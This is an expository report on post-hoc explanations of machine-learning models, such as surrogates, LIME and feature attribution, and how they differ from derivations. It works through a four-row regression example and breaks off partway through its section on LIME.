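# Post-hoc explanations of supervised learning models and how they differ from derivations

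## Post-hoc explanations and derivations defined

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model, or of one of its predictions, that a separate procedure produces after the model is trained. It may be a sentence, a coloured overlay on a photograph, a score for each input, or a small model that imitates a large one. People want such explanations because many accurate models are too complicated for anyone to follow, yet lenders, hospitals and courts apply these models to people who are owed reasons. A derivation is stricter. It is a chain of checkable steps from the input and the model to the output, and anyone who accepts the steps has to accept the output. Researchers disagree about how far a post-hoc explanation can stand in for a derivation, partly because they use the terms loosely.

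### Supervised learning and two kinds of black box

Supervised learning fits a function to examples whose answers somebody already knows. Each example pairs a list of features (a loan applicant's age, income and debts, say) with a target (whether the applicant repaid). Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write a model as a function h that maps a feature vector x to a prediction y. If y is one of a few labels, the task is classification; if it is a number on a continuous scale, the task is regression. An error measure S compares each prediction with the known answer, for example by the squared difference (h(x) − y)². Given n training examples, the learning algorithm searches a family H of candidate functions for the one with the lowest average error:

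h* = arg min over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ S(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

For most families the search is only approximate. Its result, h*, is the trained model. Burkart and Huber distinguish the learning algorithm from the model, which matters here because h* is a fixed function once training ends. Someone who asks why h* returned 0.83 for a particular applicant is asking about that function and that applicant's numbers, and only indirectly about the search.

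Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, or that its owner keeps secret. Some models are both. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret but apparently not complicated. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it.

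An outsider studying a complicated but open model knows its input variables and the form of its function, and can use that knowledge to analyse its parts. If the model is secret, the outsider may not even be able to query it.

An interpretable model, by contrast, has a form restricted enough for people to follow its own computation. Examples include a short list of if-then rules and a linear formula with few terms. Rudin doubts that an all-purpose definition of interpretability exists, since what people can follow varies with the domain.

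### Burkart and Huber's scheme

Burkart and Huber give the two sorts of model separate letters. A black box b comes from a family such as neural networks with one hidden layer, and an interpretable model w from a family such as decision trees of depth 3. Both have the same type, with features going in and a prediction coming out. Neither is yet an explanation. For that the survey introduces another function, an "explanator" e, which takes a model together with some data and returns a member of the set E of all possible explanations:

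e : (X → Y) × (X × Y) → E

X is the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible predictions, so the first argument is a model and the second is data. An explanator always works on a trained model and makes no predictions itself. Even an interpretable model needs an explanator, if only to print its rules or rank its features.

An explanation is global or local depending on the second argument of e. If the second argument is a data set D′, e(b, D′) is a global explanation, which describes the whole model. For example, a partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. Sometimes the second argument can be left empty, as when an analyst reads the weights off a linear model. If the second argument is a single input and its prediction, e(b, (x, y)) is a local explanation, which holds only for that input and inputs close to it. Many feature attributions,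 which give each input feature a number for its share in a prediction, are local. So are counterfactual explanations, which name a small change to the input that would change the prediction.

The formula puts no condition on what e returns. Burkart and Huber want the result to be comprehensible to people, but the formula doesn't require it to be true of b. A function that returned the same sentence for every model and input would still have the right type.

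The survey also sorts methods by when the analyst addresses interpretability. In what Burkart and Huber call the "ante-hoc" approach, the analyst chooses a model from an interpretable family. In the post-hoc approach, the analyst trains whichever model predicts best and looks for an explanation afterwards. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, make much the same distinction between "model-based" and "post hoc" methods. They add that restricting a model's form can reduce accuracy on complex data, whereas a post-hoc method leaves the predictions unchanged. Rudin disputes that this loss of accuracy is common when the features are already meaningful.

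A surrogate model is an interpretable model w that the analyst fits to the outputs of b rather than to the true answers, either over all inputs (a global surrogate) or near one input (a local surrogate). Although w is simple by design, it is a post-hoc explanation because b still makes the predictions.

The path that an input takes through a decision tree is harder to classify. Burkart and Huber list such paths among local explanations, and they treat all generation of explanations as post-hoc. That is correct as to timing, but the path is the tree's own computation written out, while a surrogate carries out a second computation. The definition at the start of this section requires a separate procedure as well as later timing, so under that narrower usage, a path that someone simply reads off the tree is not a post-hoc explanation.

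### Lipton's division

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) draws a similar distinction, based on what people want when they ask for interpretability. Some want to know how the model works, and Lipton calls the property they want transparency. Others want any further information they can extract from the model, and post-hoc explanations may be enough for them. Lipton divides them this way for convenience and says the division is not absolute.

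Transparency has three forms. In the first, a model is *simulatable*, meaning that a person could use the input and parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton distinguishes two versions of this, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. They can differ in a decision tree because the number of nodes may grow much faster than the length of the path any one input takes. A person may then be able to trace a single prediction by hand even though the whole tree is too large for anyone to understand.

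*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. A tree node for patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150 meets this requirement, but a model that uses anonymous or heavily engineered features does not, however small it is. Even a parameter whose meaning seems clear can be misleading. In a linear model, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

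*Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the learning procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution. For deep networks, Lipton knew of no comparable guarantee that training would succeed on a new problem. This form of transparency is the least relevant to why an applicant got a particular score, because it concerns the search for h* rather than h* itself.

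Lipton concludes that no family of models is inherently interpretable. A linear model with very many terms, an unwieldy rule list or a very deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

On the post-hoc side Lipton describes four common types:

- **Text.** A second model generates sentences about the first. In one system that Lipton cites, a model chooses actions and another, trained on explanations that human players had given, puts its strategy into words. Lipton warns that these may not describe the decisions faithfully, "however plausible they appear".
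- **Visualization.** An analyst plots a network's internal representations so that similar cases lie near each other, or alters an image step by step until chosen units in the network respond more strongly. In one such experiment dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the network had trained on so many animals.
- **Local explanation.** A saliency map marks the pixels whose change would most affect the output. Another method fits a sparse linear model around a single input.
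- **Example.** The procedure finds the cases that lie closest to the present one in the network's internal representation, much as a doctor might cite earlier patients in support of a treatment.

None of the four has to retrace the steps the model took to reach its prediction. Lipton still accepts them as explanations because they can carry useful information and apply to models that no person could simulate. Lipton also points out that they are the only kind humans give, since the way we make decisions may be distinct from the way we explain them.

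### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's "true reasoning process". They credit both notions to earlier writers but found in their survey that many authors had conflated them. They also admit that faithfulness is hard to define, because it is unclear what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two of them. To avoid some of this difficulty, this report will use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes.

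Murdoch and colleagues use a related term, descriptive accuracy, for how well an interpretation captures the relationships that a model has learned. They distinguish it from predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the data. Errors can enter at either stage, so even a perfectly faithful account of a bad model may be wrong about the world.

Fidelity is how closely an explaining model's outputs agree with those of the model it explains. It is narrower than faithfulness and easier to measure. Burkart and Huber use the same error measure S as before, with the black box's output in place of the true answer, and average S(w(x), b(x)) over a set of inputs. A lower average means higher fidelity. This method only works if the explanation can itself make predictions, which a heat map can't. Jacovi and Goldberg mention a workaround in which people see the input and the explanation and try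 to guess the model's output.

An explanation can be plausible and have high fidelity without being faithful, as an example from Rudin shows. Suppose a black box uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both features correlate with race in the data sets Rudin has worked with, so an analyst could fit an explaining model that predicts arrest from race and matches the black box fairly well. The explaining model would have high fidelity, but it would be unfaithful because the black box does not use race in its calculation. It might still seem plausible to a reader who already suspected racial bias.

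An explanation can also be faithful without being convincing. A printout of every weight in a network and every multiplication for one prisoner's file would be entirely faithful, but hardly anyone would find it convincing or even readable. A sentence generator trained on explanations that people wrote may be convincing every time, but there is no guarantee that it is faithful, and it makes no predictions from which to compute fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge in a recidivism case who takes such an explanation for the model's actual reasoning, and suggest that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination.

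Low fidelity counts against faithfulness, because an explaining model and a black box that give different outputs for the same input cannot be carrying out the same computation on it. High fidelity shows that their computations match only if we also assume that models with the same predictions compute them in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind many published tests, without endorsing it, and Rudin's race example is a direct counterexample.

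They also argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. Rudin makes a similar observation but draws the harsher conclusion that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere.

### What counts as a derivation

There are no partial derivations, because a set of steps either entails the output or does not. "Derivation" is this report's own term, not an established one in the field. Rudin's closest phrase is "the actual computations of the model", which she uses when discussing a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored parts of training images. The network adds up the weighted similarities to reach its answer, and those similarities also serve as the explanation.

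Two things of different strength meet the definition. The first is the full computation, meaning every operation that leads from this x to this y. For a large neural network, this may involve billions of multiplications, which a computer can check but a person cannot. A complicated black box therefore still has a derivation for each of its predictions, but not a short one. A secret black box may have a derivation short enough to fit on a page, but only the owner can see it. Lipton's simulatable models are those whose full computation a person could carry out.

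The second, stronger kind of derivation is a proof that stated conditions guarantee the output. Rudin describes a lending model that denies a loan if any one of several conditions holds. One condition is at least one recent delinquency together with a high percentage of delinquent trades. An applicant who meets it is denied whatever else her credit history contains. The proof covers every file that meets the condition, while the full computation establishes the output only for hers. The proof also shows that no change elsewhere in her file would have helped, which a record of the arithmetic might not show. A smallest set of feature values that guarantees a prediction is called a sufficient set, or an abductive explanation.

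The guarantee is stronger but harder to derive. Running the model once requires only a single input, whereas proving the guarantee requires showing that no combination of the remaining features would produce a different output. With many features, there may be far too many combinations to try one by one. Neither kind of derivation shows whether the lender's policy is sensible or whether the applicant would have defaulted.

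### The four-row example

The difference is easiest to see in a model small enough to check by hand. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses one as its second running example. This regression model, f, has two features, each either 0 or 1, so there are only four possible inputs.

| Row | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output f |
|---|---|---|---|
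| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same function written as a regression tree needs at most two questions:

```
Is feature 1 equal to 1?
 ├── yes → output 1
 └── no  → Is feature 2 equal to 1?
            ├── yes → output 3/2
            └── no  → output −1/2
```

The prediction to explain is the one in row 4, f(1,1) = 1.

The three authors designed the model, rather than training it, as a test case for a popular kind of feature attribution, and they trace it to an earlier paper, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, a companion paper by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), gives the four outputs, in the order of the table, as 1 − 6α, 1 + 2α, 1 and 1, where α can be any real number. Setting α to 1/4 gives the values above, and other choices give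 any number of models of the same form. Two binary features are far simpler than a credit file or a photograph, so success on this model would tell us little about how an explanation method performs on a large one. But if a method fails here, the model's complexity can't be the reason.

The derivation of f(1,1) = 1 takes one step:

Feature 1 equals 1, so the output is 1.

This is the tree's full computation for the input (1,1), because the first question leads straight to an output. It is also a proof of the stronger kind. The step does not use feature 2, so it holds for either value of that feature, as rows 3 and 4 of the table confirm.

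The two strengths coincide here only because of how the tree is built. Looking up row 4 in the table is also a full computation of f and gives the same 1, but it doesn't show what the output would be if feature 2 were 0. Finding that out requires looking at row 3 as well. For the input (0,1), the tree tests both features before it reaches 3/2, so the derivation has to use both values.

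## Whether a faithful explanation would have to be the model itself

The one-step derivation of f(1,1) = 1 is both short and true. Rudin argues that an explanation of a complicated black box can't be both. By "explanation" she means a second model that should replicate most of what the black box does, and her argument depends on that definition. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose an explanation is completely faithful to what the black box computes.
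2. Then the explanation equals the black box.
3. Nobody would then need the black box, because the explanation could make all the predictions.
4. In that case the black box was interpretable after all.
5. A true black box is not interpretable, so any explanation of it must be wrong somewhere.

Rudin takes for granted that people can follow the explanation. Without that assumption, a copy of the black box would count as an explanation of it.

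Rudin also makes a practical argument. If an explaining model agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and she concludes that people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box.

### Equal outputs and equal steps

Two programs can be equal in the sense that they return the same output for every input, or in the sense that they also get there by the same steps. Suppose the model in use is the regression tree for the four-row example, and an analyst explains it with a formula:

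g(x₁, x₂) = −1/2 + (3/2)x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₁x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two features. The formula gives −1/2, 3/2, 1 and 1 for the four rows, exactly as the tree does, so its fidelity is perfect. For the input (1,1) the sum is −1/2 + 3/2 + 2 − 2 = 1. A reader would think that feature 2 added 2 to the output and that its combination with feature 1 subtracted 2 again. But for this input the tree tests only feature 1 before returning its output.

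Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness and agreement in steps explanatory faithfulness. They define explanatory faithfulness for neural networks, which compute in layers. An explanation must give intermediate values for each layer, and it is faithful to the extent that these match the network's over some distribution of inputs. By analogy, g is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to the tree.

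If "equal" means equal in outputs, Rudin is right that a perfect explanation could replace the black box, but that doesn't mean the black box was interpretable. Someone could train a network with a thousand weights to reproduce the four rows exactly. Few people would want to follow its arithmetic, even though the function it computes is simple enough for the short formula g to give all its outputs.

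Rudin could reply that such a network is not a black box, since she defines a black box as a *function* too complicated for anyone to comprehend. That reply saves the argument but makes it harder to apply, because an analyst looking at a large network can't tell whether the function it computes has a short description that nobody has found yet. The argument also fails for models that are merely secret, since an outsider with query access could copy a secret version of the four-row model with only four queries.

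How often a short, exact description exists depends partly on counting. With 30 yes-or-no features there are 2³⁰ possible inputs, about a billion. A model that answers yes or no to each input could be any of about 2 to the power of a billion functions. A page of text holds perhaps 25,000 bits, so there are only about 2 to the power of 25,000 one-page explanations, and almost none of the functions can have an exact explanation that fits on a page.

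Trained models are not arbitrary functions, however. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network generalises to new data only to the extent that it has picked up regularities, and that these regularities make a short description possible. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms such networks learn, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. If the conjecture is true, many networks that now look like black boxes have faithful explanations that people could follow. Rudin's conclusion still holds for any network where the conjecture fails.

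An explanation that has to match the model's steps need not list every operation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a network's algorithm from the matrix multiplications that implement it, and apply their notion of faithfulness to the algorithm. Someone who says that a program sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are out of order can be exactly right while leaving out details such as where the computer stores the numbers.

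### Partial statements that are true

Rudin's argument doesn't allow for an explanation that is true but incomplete. "If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1" is true of the tree and explains the prediction in row 4, but it doesn't give the model's output for rows 1 and 2, so it couldn't replace the model. Similarly, an applicant who meets one condition of the lending rule from the previous section can know for certain why the lender refused her without knowing the other conditions.

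So the argument works against explanations that claim to replace the model for every input, but not against every true statement about the model.

A true statement about a model may still be useless as an explanation. For example, "the output is never more than 3/2" is true of the four-row model but explains nothing about row 4. Rudin similarly objects that an explanation may leave out so much that it makes no sense, even when both it and the black box are correct.

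True statements can also mislead. Averaged over the rows of the example, the output is 5/4 when feature 2 is 1 and 1/4 when feature 2 is 0. A chart of these averages would correctly show that feature 2 is associated with an increase of 1 on average. Someone who asked why f(1,1) = 1 and was given this chart as the explanation would probably conclude that feature 2 had raised the output, but in row 4, switching feature 2 off changes nothing. Rudin proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, which seems sensible.

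### What 90% agreement shows

If a lender's black box scores 1,000 applicants and an explaining model matches its scores for 900 of them, the 90% agreement rate doesn't show where the 100 mismatches are. They may be scattered at random, or they may include every applicant under 25. In the second case, the explanations would fail completely for that group despite the 90% overall agreement.

But the lender has both models, so instead of relying on the average, it can compare their outputs for each applicant and withhold the explanation whenever they differ. The lender can therefore know whether a given explanation has the correct output, which partly answers Rudin's worry that we can't know whether an explanation is correct.

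The two models agree on the remaining 900 applicants, but this doesn't show that their predictions rest on the same features. They may not, as in Rudin's example of the explaining model that predicts arrest from race. Her calculation can therefore understate the share of unfaithful explanations, which is at least 10% and could be 100%.

Her further step from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box is harder to defend. The lender can check the black box's predictions against what borrowers later did. If the predictions were right for 95% of borrowers, that figure doesn't change because a second model imitates the black box badly. The lender has lost one possible reason to trust the black box, which is serious only if the lender's other reasons are weak.

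Lipton points out that if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose. But test data may not resemble the conditions in which people use the model. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. In the records, asthma patients did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had then used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would have received less of the treatment that had kept their risk low.

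Accuracy on the old records would not have revealed the problem, but a reader who could see how the model treated asthma might have noticed it. An explaining model that agreed with the black box on 90% of patients could easily miss it, especially if asthma patients were mostly in the other 10%. Rudin's distrust is justified in a case like this because the test score was not enough, and it would still not be enough if the explaining model agreed with the black box on every past patient but used different features.

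Rudin also notes that a second model gives engineers more to troubleshoot. When an explanation looks strange, they have to work out whether the black box or the explaining model is at fault. This seems to me a sounder practical objection than the inference from 90%.

### Explanations that inform and explanations that persuade

Lipton judges post-hoc explanations by how well they serve their purpose. A doctoral student who asks her advisor where to submit a paper may get only the name of a conference. Even if the advisor is right, the student can't combine that answer with what she knows. A few words about similar papers would help her, even if they didn't describe how the advisor reached the answer. In the same way, a diagnosis model that points to similar cases can inform a doctor without showing how it works.

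People may choose explanations that satisfy them over ones that are true of the model. A company might, for example, ask customers to rate their satisfaction with several explanation methods and keep the one with the highest rating. This procedure doesn't compare the explanations with the model, so a false explanation will win if customers prefer it to a true one. Lipton warns that developers may in this way, deliberately or not, produce "misleading but plausible explanations". Lipton compares this to hiring and college admissions, where institutions have disguised racial or gender discrimination by attributing decisions to qualities such as leadership or originality.

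Lipton argues that anyone who claims post-hoc interpretability should state a clear objective and show evidence that the explanation achieves it. The evidence has to suit the objective. If the aim is to help doctors catch wrong diagnoses, a trial can compare doctors who see the explanations with doctors who don't. A good result would not show that the explanations identify the features the model used, which is a different objective.

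Burkart and Huber's survey lists several criteria for a good explanation, including relevance to the user's goals, comprehensibility and persuasiveness, where an explanation is persuasive if it rests on facts the user already believes. The survey also cites a review of psychological research, which found that people prefer explanations that are concise, select a few causes, fit the social setting, and show why one thing happened and not another. People also rate an explanation more highly when it confirms their beliefs. These criteria and preferences all concern the audience, so an explanation could satisfy every one of them and still be false of the model.

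The simplest measures in the survey have a similar gap, because researchers can compute them without running the black box. They count the rules in a rule list, the nodes in a tree or the conditions in each rule, assuming that people find smaller explanations easier to follow. Fidelity does involve the black box, but only its outputs. Burkart and Huber conclude that although the field has a standard procedure for measuring accuracy, it has none for measuring explainability and comparing methods, and they ask for more user studies.

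They come close to Rudin's premise on whether an explanation can be fully faithful. In their view, an explanation can at best approximate the decision process in a way a person can understand. They also ask, as she does, whether a given problem needs a black box at all, and they call for more research comparing black boxes with interpretable models, but they don't conclude that people should stop explaining black boxes.

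### Simplified models in science

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares approximate explanations of black boxes to the simplified models that scientists use. Newtonian physics is good enough for much everyday engineering, although it breaks down at very large and very small scales. Engineers can rely on it because they know roughly where it stops working. According to the paper, users of an explaining model must likewise know which inputs it is reliable for, which it fails on and which nobody has checked.

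The four-row example shows how much this condition matters. An explaining model that always returns 1 agrees with f on only two of the four inputs, or 50%. But if the analyst adds that it holds only when feature 1 is 1, it becomes the statement "if feature 1 is 1, the output is 1", which is partial but true. For someone asking about row 4, that statement is more useful than an explaining model that is right on 90% of inputs, if nobody knows which ones.

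For large models, it is difficult to find the limits within which an approximation holds. Mittelstadt and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers generally avoided testing their approximations or fully working out where they held. They expected most available methods to give explanations that were at best "locally reliable but globally misleading". An expert who knows the limits can still use an approximation to explore what would happen if the data were different, but a customer who is given one to explain a refusal usually doesn't know them and may mistake a local pattern for a general rule.

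Some philosophers defend explanatory models as idealizations, which are distortions that scientists introduce on purpose. According to *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a conference abstract, the goal of an explanation is to enable the people concerned to understand why a system made a decision. An explanatory model can do this, when things go well, by serving as an idealized representation of the black box. If so, the model doesn't need to be perfectly faithful to the black box or use the same algorithm.

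In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) replies to Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong. Scientists have not historically required explanations to be strictly true, so falsehood alone can't disqualify one. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, and physicists still use it to explain how gases behave.

Some distortions are harmful, and *SIDEs* gives an example. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The institute later removed this simplification because it put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms.

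Both models contain falsehoods, but whether a falsehood matters plausibly depends on the question being asked. The size of the molecules makes little difference to what people want to know about a gas at ordinary pressures. In the Dutch model, the distortion affected what people wanted to know, which was how much of the pollution came from each source.

Explaining models pass this test for some purposes and fail it for others. If a prison service only wants a rough forecast of how many people the black box will flag, it may not matter that the explaining model that predicts arrest from race uses the wrong feature. But if a defendant wants to know which features led the black box to flag him, that model gives the wrong answer. The idealization defence therefore answers the claim that a false explanation is worthless, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation is a good one. The analogy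 with physics is also imperfect, because physicists know which falsehoods they put into the ideal gas law, whereas an analyst who fits an explaining model by computer may not know where it departs from the black box.

Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree fits well with this. Rudin's argument, where it works, shows that a short replacement for a complicated model can't be perfectly faithful. It doesn't show how faithful the replacement is, which people need to know when deciding whether to use it. But a single grade has the same weakness as the 90% figure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition compares intermediate values over a whole distribution of inputs, and those values can match well overall but poorly for a particular applicant.

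### Derivations that do not explain

A derivation avoids all these problems of approximation, since its conclusion has to be true if its steps are correct. Philosophers once hoped that this was also what made something an explanation. Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, trace the modern debate to a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. In their deductive-nomological account ("nomological" means concerning laws), an explanation is a valid deduction. Its premises are particular conditions and at least one universal law, and its conclusion is the event to be explained. For example:

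- Condition: someone placed a cool sample of mercury in hot water.
- Condition: mercury is a metal.
- Law: all metals expand when heated.
- Conclusion: the mercury expanded.

The derivation for row 4 has the same form. The condition is that feature 1 is 1, the "law" is that the tree returns 1 whenever feature 1 is 1, and the conclusion is that the tree returned 1. The law holds only for this tree, but Mittelstadt and colleagues note that people who ask about a model don't expect a law of nature. They want to know how the variables in that model are related.

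On this account, prediction and explanation have the same logical structure, but critics found counterexamples, the best known of which concerns a flagpole. If the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon and the pole is 10 metres tall, geometry and the laws of light entail that the shadow is about 17.3 metres long. This is a reasonable explanation of the shadow. One can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow and the position of the sun. That deduction is just as valid, but it doesn't explain the height, which was set by whoever made the pole.

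The four-row model allows the same reversal. It returns −1/2 only for the input (0,0), so anyone who sees that output can prove that both features were 0. But the output is not the reason they were 0. If the features recorded facts about a borrower, the reason would be something in the borrower's life.

This objection doesn't apply to a trace of a neural network's multiplications if the trace runs forwards. Such a trace starts with the input and follows the order in which the computer produced the output, so it goes from cause to effect, as the explanation of the shadow does. The flagpole example shows that validity alone isn't enough for an explanation, because a deduction that ran backwards through the same arithmetic could be equally valid.

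The trace does worse with another counterexample, which Valentino and Freitas take from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. John Jones is male and regularly takes birth control pills. Males who regularly take birth control pills don't become pregnant. Therefore John Jones doesn't become pregnant. Every premise may be true and the deduction is valid, but the pills aren't the reason he doesn't become pregnant.

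The formula g contains a premise of this kind. To reach g(1,1) = 1, it uses feature 2's value of 1 to add 2 and then subtract 2. If feature 2 were 0, both terms would be 0 and the result would still be 1. A network may do this on a much larger scale. A trace of its millions of multiplications includes the value of every input feature, even if later steps cancel some of them or multiply them by zero. The trace proves that the output is correct for this input, but it doesn't separate the features that mattered from those that, like John Jones's pills, could have been different without changing the result. Separating them requires the stronger kind of derivation, which in row 4 keeps feature 1 and drops feature 2.

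The remaining problem is the length of the trace. A person checking one multiplication a second would need more than eleven days without sleep to check a million. Hempel and Oppenheim's schema sets no limit on the number of premises, so someone who accepts it can say that the trace explains the output even though nobody can take the explanation in.

Using the model as its own explanation will not satisfy those who think explanations should produce understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers can know every weight in a network and compute its output for any input, and still not understand it. They connect understanding with compression. On their account, a good explanation replaces many observations with something shorter from which one can recover or predict them. They add that shortness isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to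 understand.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher's account of explanation, which Valentino and Freitas also describe, supports the same conclusion. For Kitcher, to explain something is to show that it follows from a pattern that also covers many other cases, and if two theories cover the same cases, the one with fewer premises explains better. By this standard, the tree's rule explains rows 3 and 4 better than the formula g does, because both cover the two rows but the rule needs only feature 1. For a large network, there may be no known rule of this kind. The trace is then the only derivation available, and although a computer can confirm every line of it, a loan applicant who read it would not learn what had counted against her.

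## Surrogate models fitted to a black box

When the full trace of a prediction is too long for anyone to follow, an analyst can read a surrogate model. Engineers instead use "surrogate" to mean a fast emulator of a computationally demanding simulation, and this emulator may itself be a black box (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*).

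### Global surrogates

Burkart and Huber treat the fitting of a surrogate as an optimisation problem:

w* = arg min over w in I of (1/|P|) Σ S(w(x), b(x)), summing over every x in P

As before, b is the black box, w is an interpretable model and S is the error measure. The model w comes from a family I, and the analyst chooses a set P of |P| inputs. The surrogate w* is the model in I with the highest fidelity on those inputs. The formula doesn't use the true answers, so a perfect surrogate would copy the black box's mistakes too.

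For a global surrogate, P consists of the training inputs, or a sample that represents the inputs b will receive. For a local surrogate, P is a neighbourhood of a single input. Burkart and Huber's definition allows any neighbourhood.

To build a global surrogate tree, the analyst runs the black box on each training input and trains a small tree on the outputs as if they were the true answers. Suppose the tree for the four-row example is limited to one split. Splitting on feature 2 gives two groups with average outputs of 1/4 and 5/4, and a total squared error of 1.25. Splitting on feature 1 gives averages of 1/2 and 1, and a total squared error of 2. The best one-split tree therefore uses feature 2 and predicts 5/4 for row 4. It leaves out feature 1, the only feature in the derivation of f(1,1) = 1.

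A second round of questions makes the surrogate exact but doesn't remove the problem. Tree-building algorithms usually choose the best first question and never revise it, so the larger tree would still begin with feature 2. It would test both features for row 4, while f's own tree tests only one.

A linear surrogate, fitted to all four rows by least squares, comes out as 0.5x₁ + 1.0x₂:

| Input | Model's output | Surrogate's output | Error |
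|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0,1) | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The squared errors add up to 1. Predicting the mean output, 0.75, for every row would have given a total of 2.25. The linear surrogate therefore explains 1 − 1/2.25, or about 56%, of the variance.

The surrogate's coefficient for feature 1 is +0.5, the average of two opposite effects. Switching feature 1 on raises the output by 1.5 when feature 2 is off and lowers it by 0.5 when feature 2 is on. Feature 2 is on in row 4, so the coefficient has the wrong sign for that row.

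### LIME

A surrogate can imitate the black box only near the input in question, rather than everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed a way to do this in *Why Should I Trust You?* and called it LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It is "model-agnostic" because it only needs to query the black box, so it works with any kind of model. They require the explanation to be faithful to the model's behaviour only near the input.

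LIME explains a prediction for an input x in five steps:

1. **Divide the input into parts that people recognise.** For a text these are its words, and for a photograph they are patches of similar pixels. The black box may use quite different features internally.
2. **Perturb the input.** The program makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts missing. It deletes words or greys out patches.
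3. **Query the model.** The program runs the black box on each altered copy z and records the output b(z). For a classifier, this is usually the probability of the class to be explained.
4. **Weight each copy by its closeness to x.** The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of 0.018.
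5. **Fit a sparse linear model.** The program first picks at most K parts with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. It then chooses their coefficients to minimise Σ π(z)(b(z) − w(z′))², where z′ is a list of 1s and 0s that records which parts z still has.

The result is a short list of words or patches, each with a positive or negative coefficient. With 5,000 samples, explaining a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining an image network's prediction took about ten minutes.

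Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits of their method. First, the parts may not capture what the model responds to. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, no list of patches can explain why. Second, if the model is strongly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the perturbed samples and showing the user the result.

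"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, tested whether LIME finds the features that a model uses. The test used decision trees and sparse logistic regressions, trained on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction relied on more than ten words. The words behind each prediction were therefore known, and LIME, which could name up to ten, recovered over 90% of them on average. This is good evidence that LIME can pick out relevant words in simple models. But the test measured recall, so it didn't penalise extra words, and it didn't check the sign or size of the coefficients.

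In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The researchers could confirm that the explanation was right in this case because they had planted the fault and checked the classifier's behaviour separately.

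### The neighbourhood in the four-row example

Both features are on in row 4, so LIME would perturb the input by switching one or both of them off. The first neighbourhood is small, containing only (1,1) and the two inputs that differ from it in one feature, (0,1) and (1,0). The linear surrogate for these three points is 1.5 − 0.5x₁ + 0x₂. The coefficient of feature 1 is now −0.5 instead of +0.5, and that of feature 2 is 0 instead of 1. Only the neighbourhood has changed, while the black box, the family of surrogates and the error measure are the same.

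A linear formula with three free parameters can fit any three outputs at these points, so this surrogate's exact fit is no evidence in its favour. At (0,0), the surrogate predicts 1.5, while the model gives −0.5.

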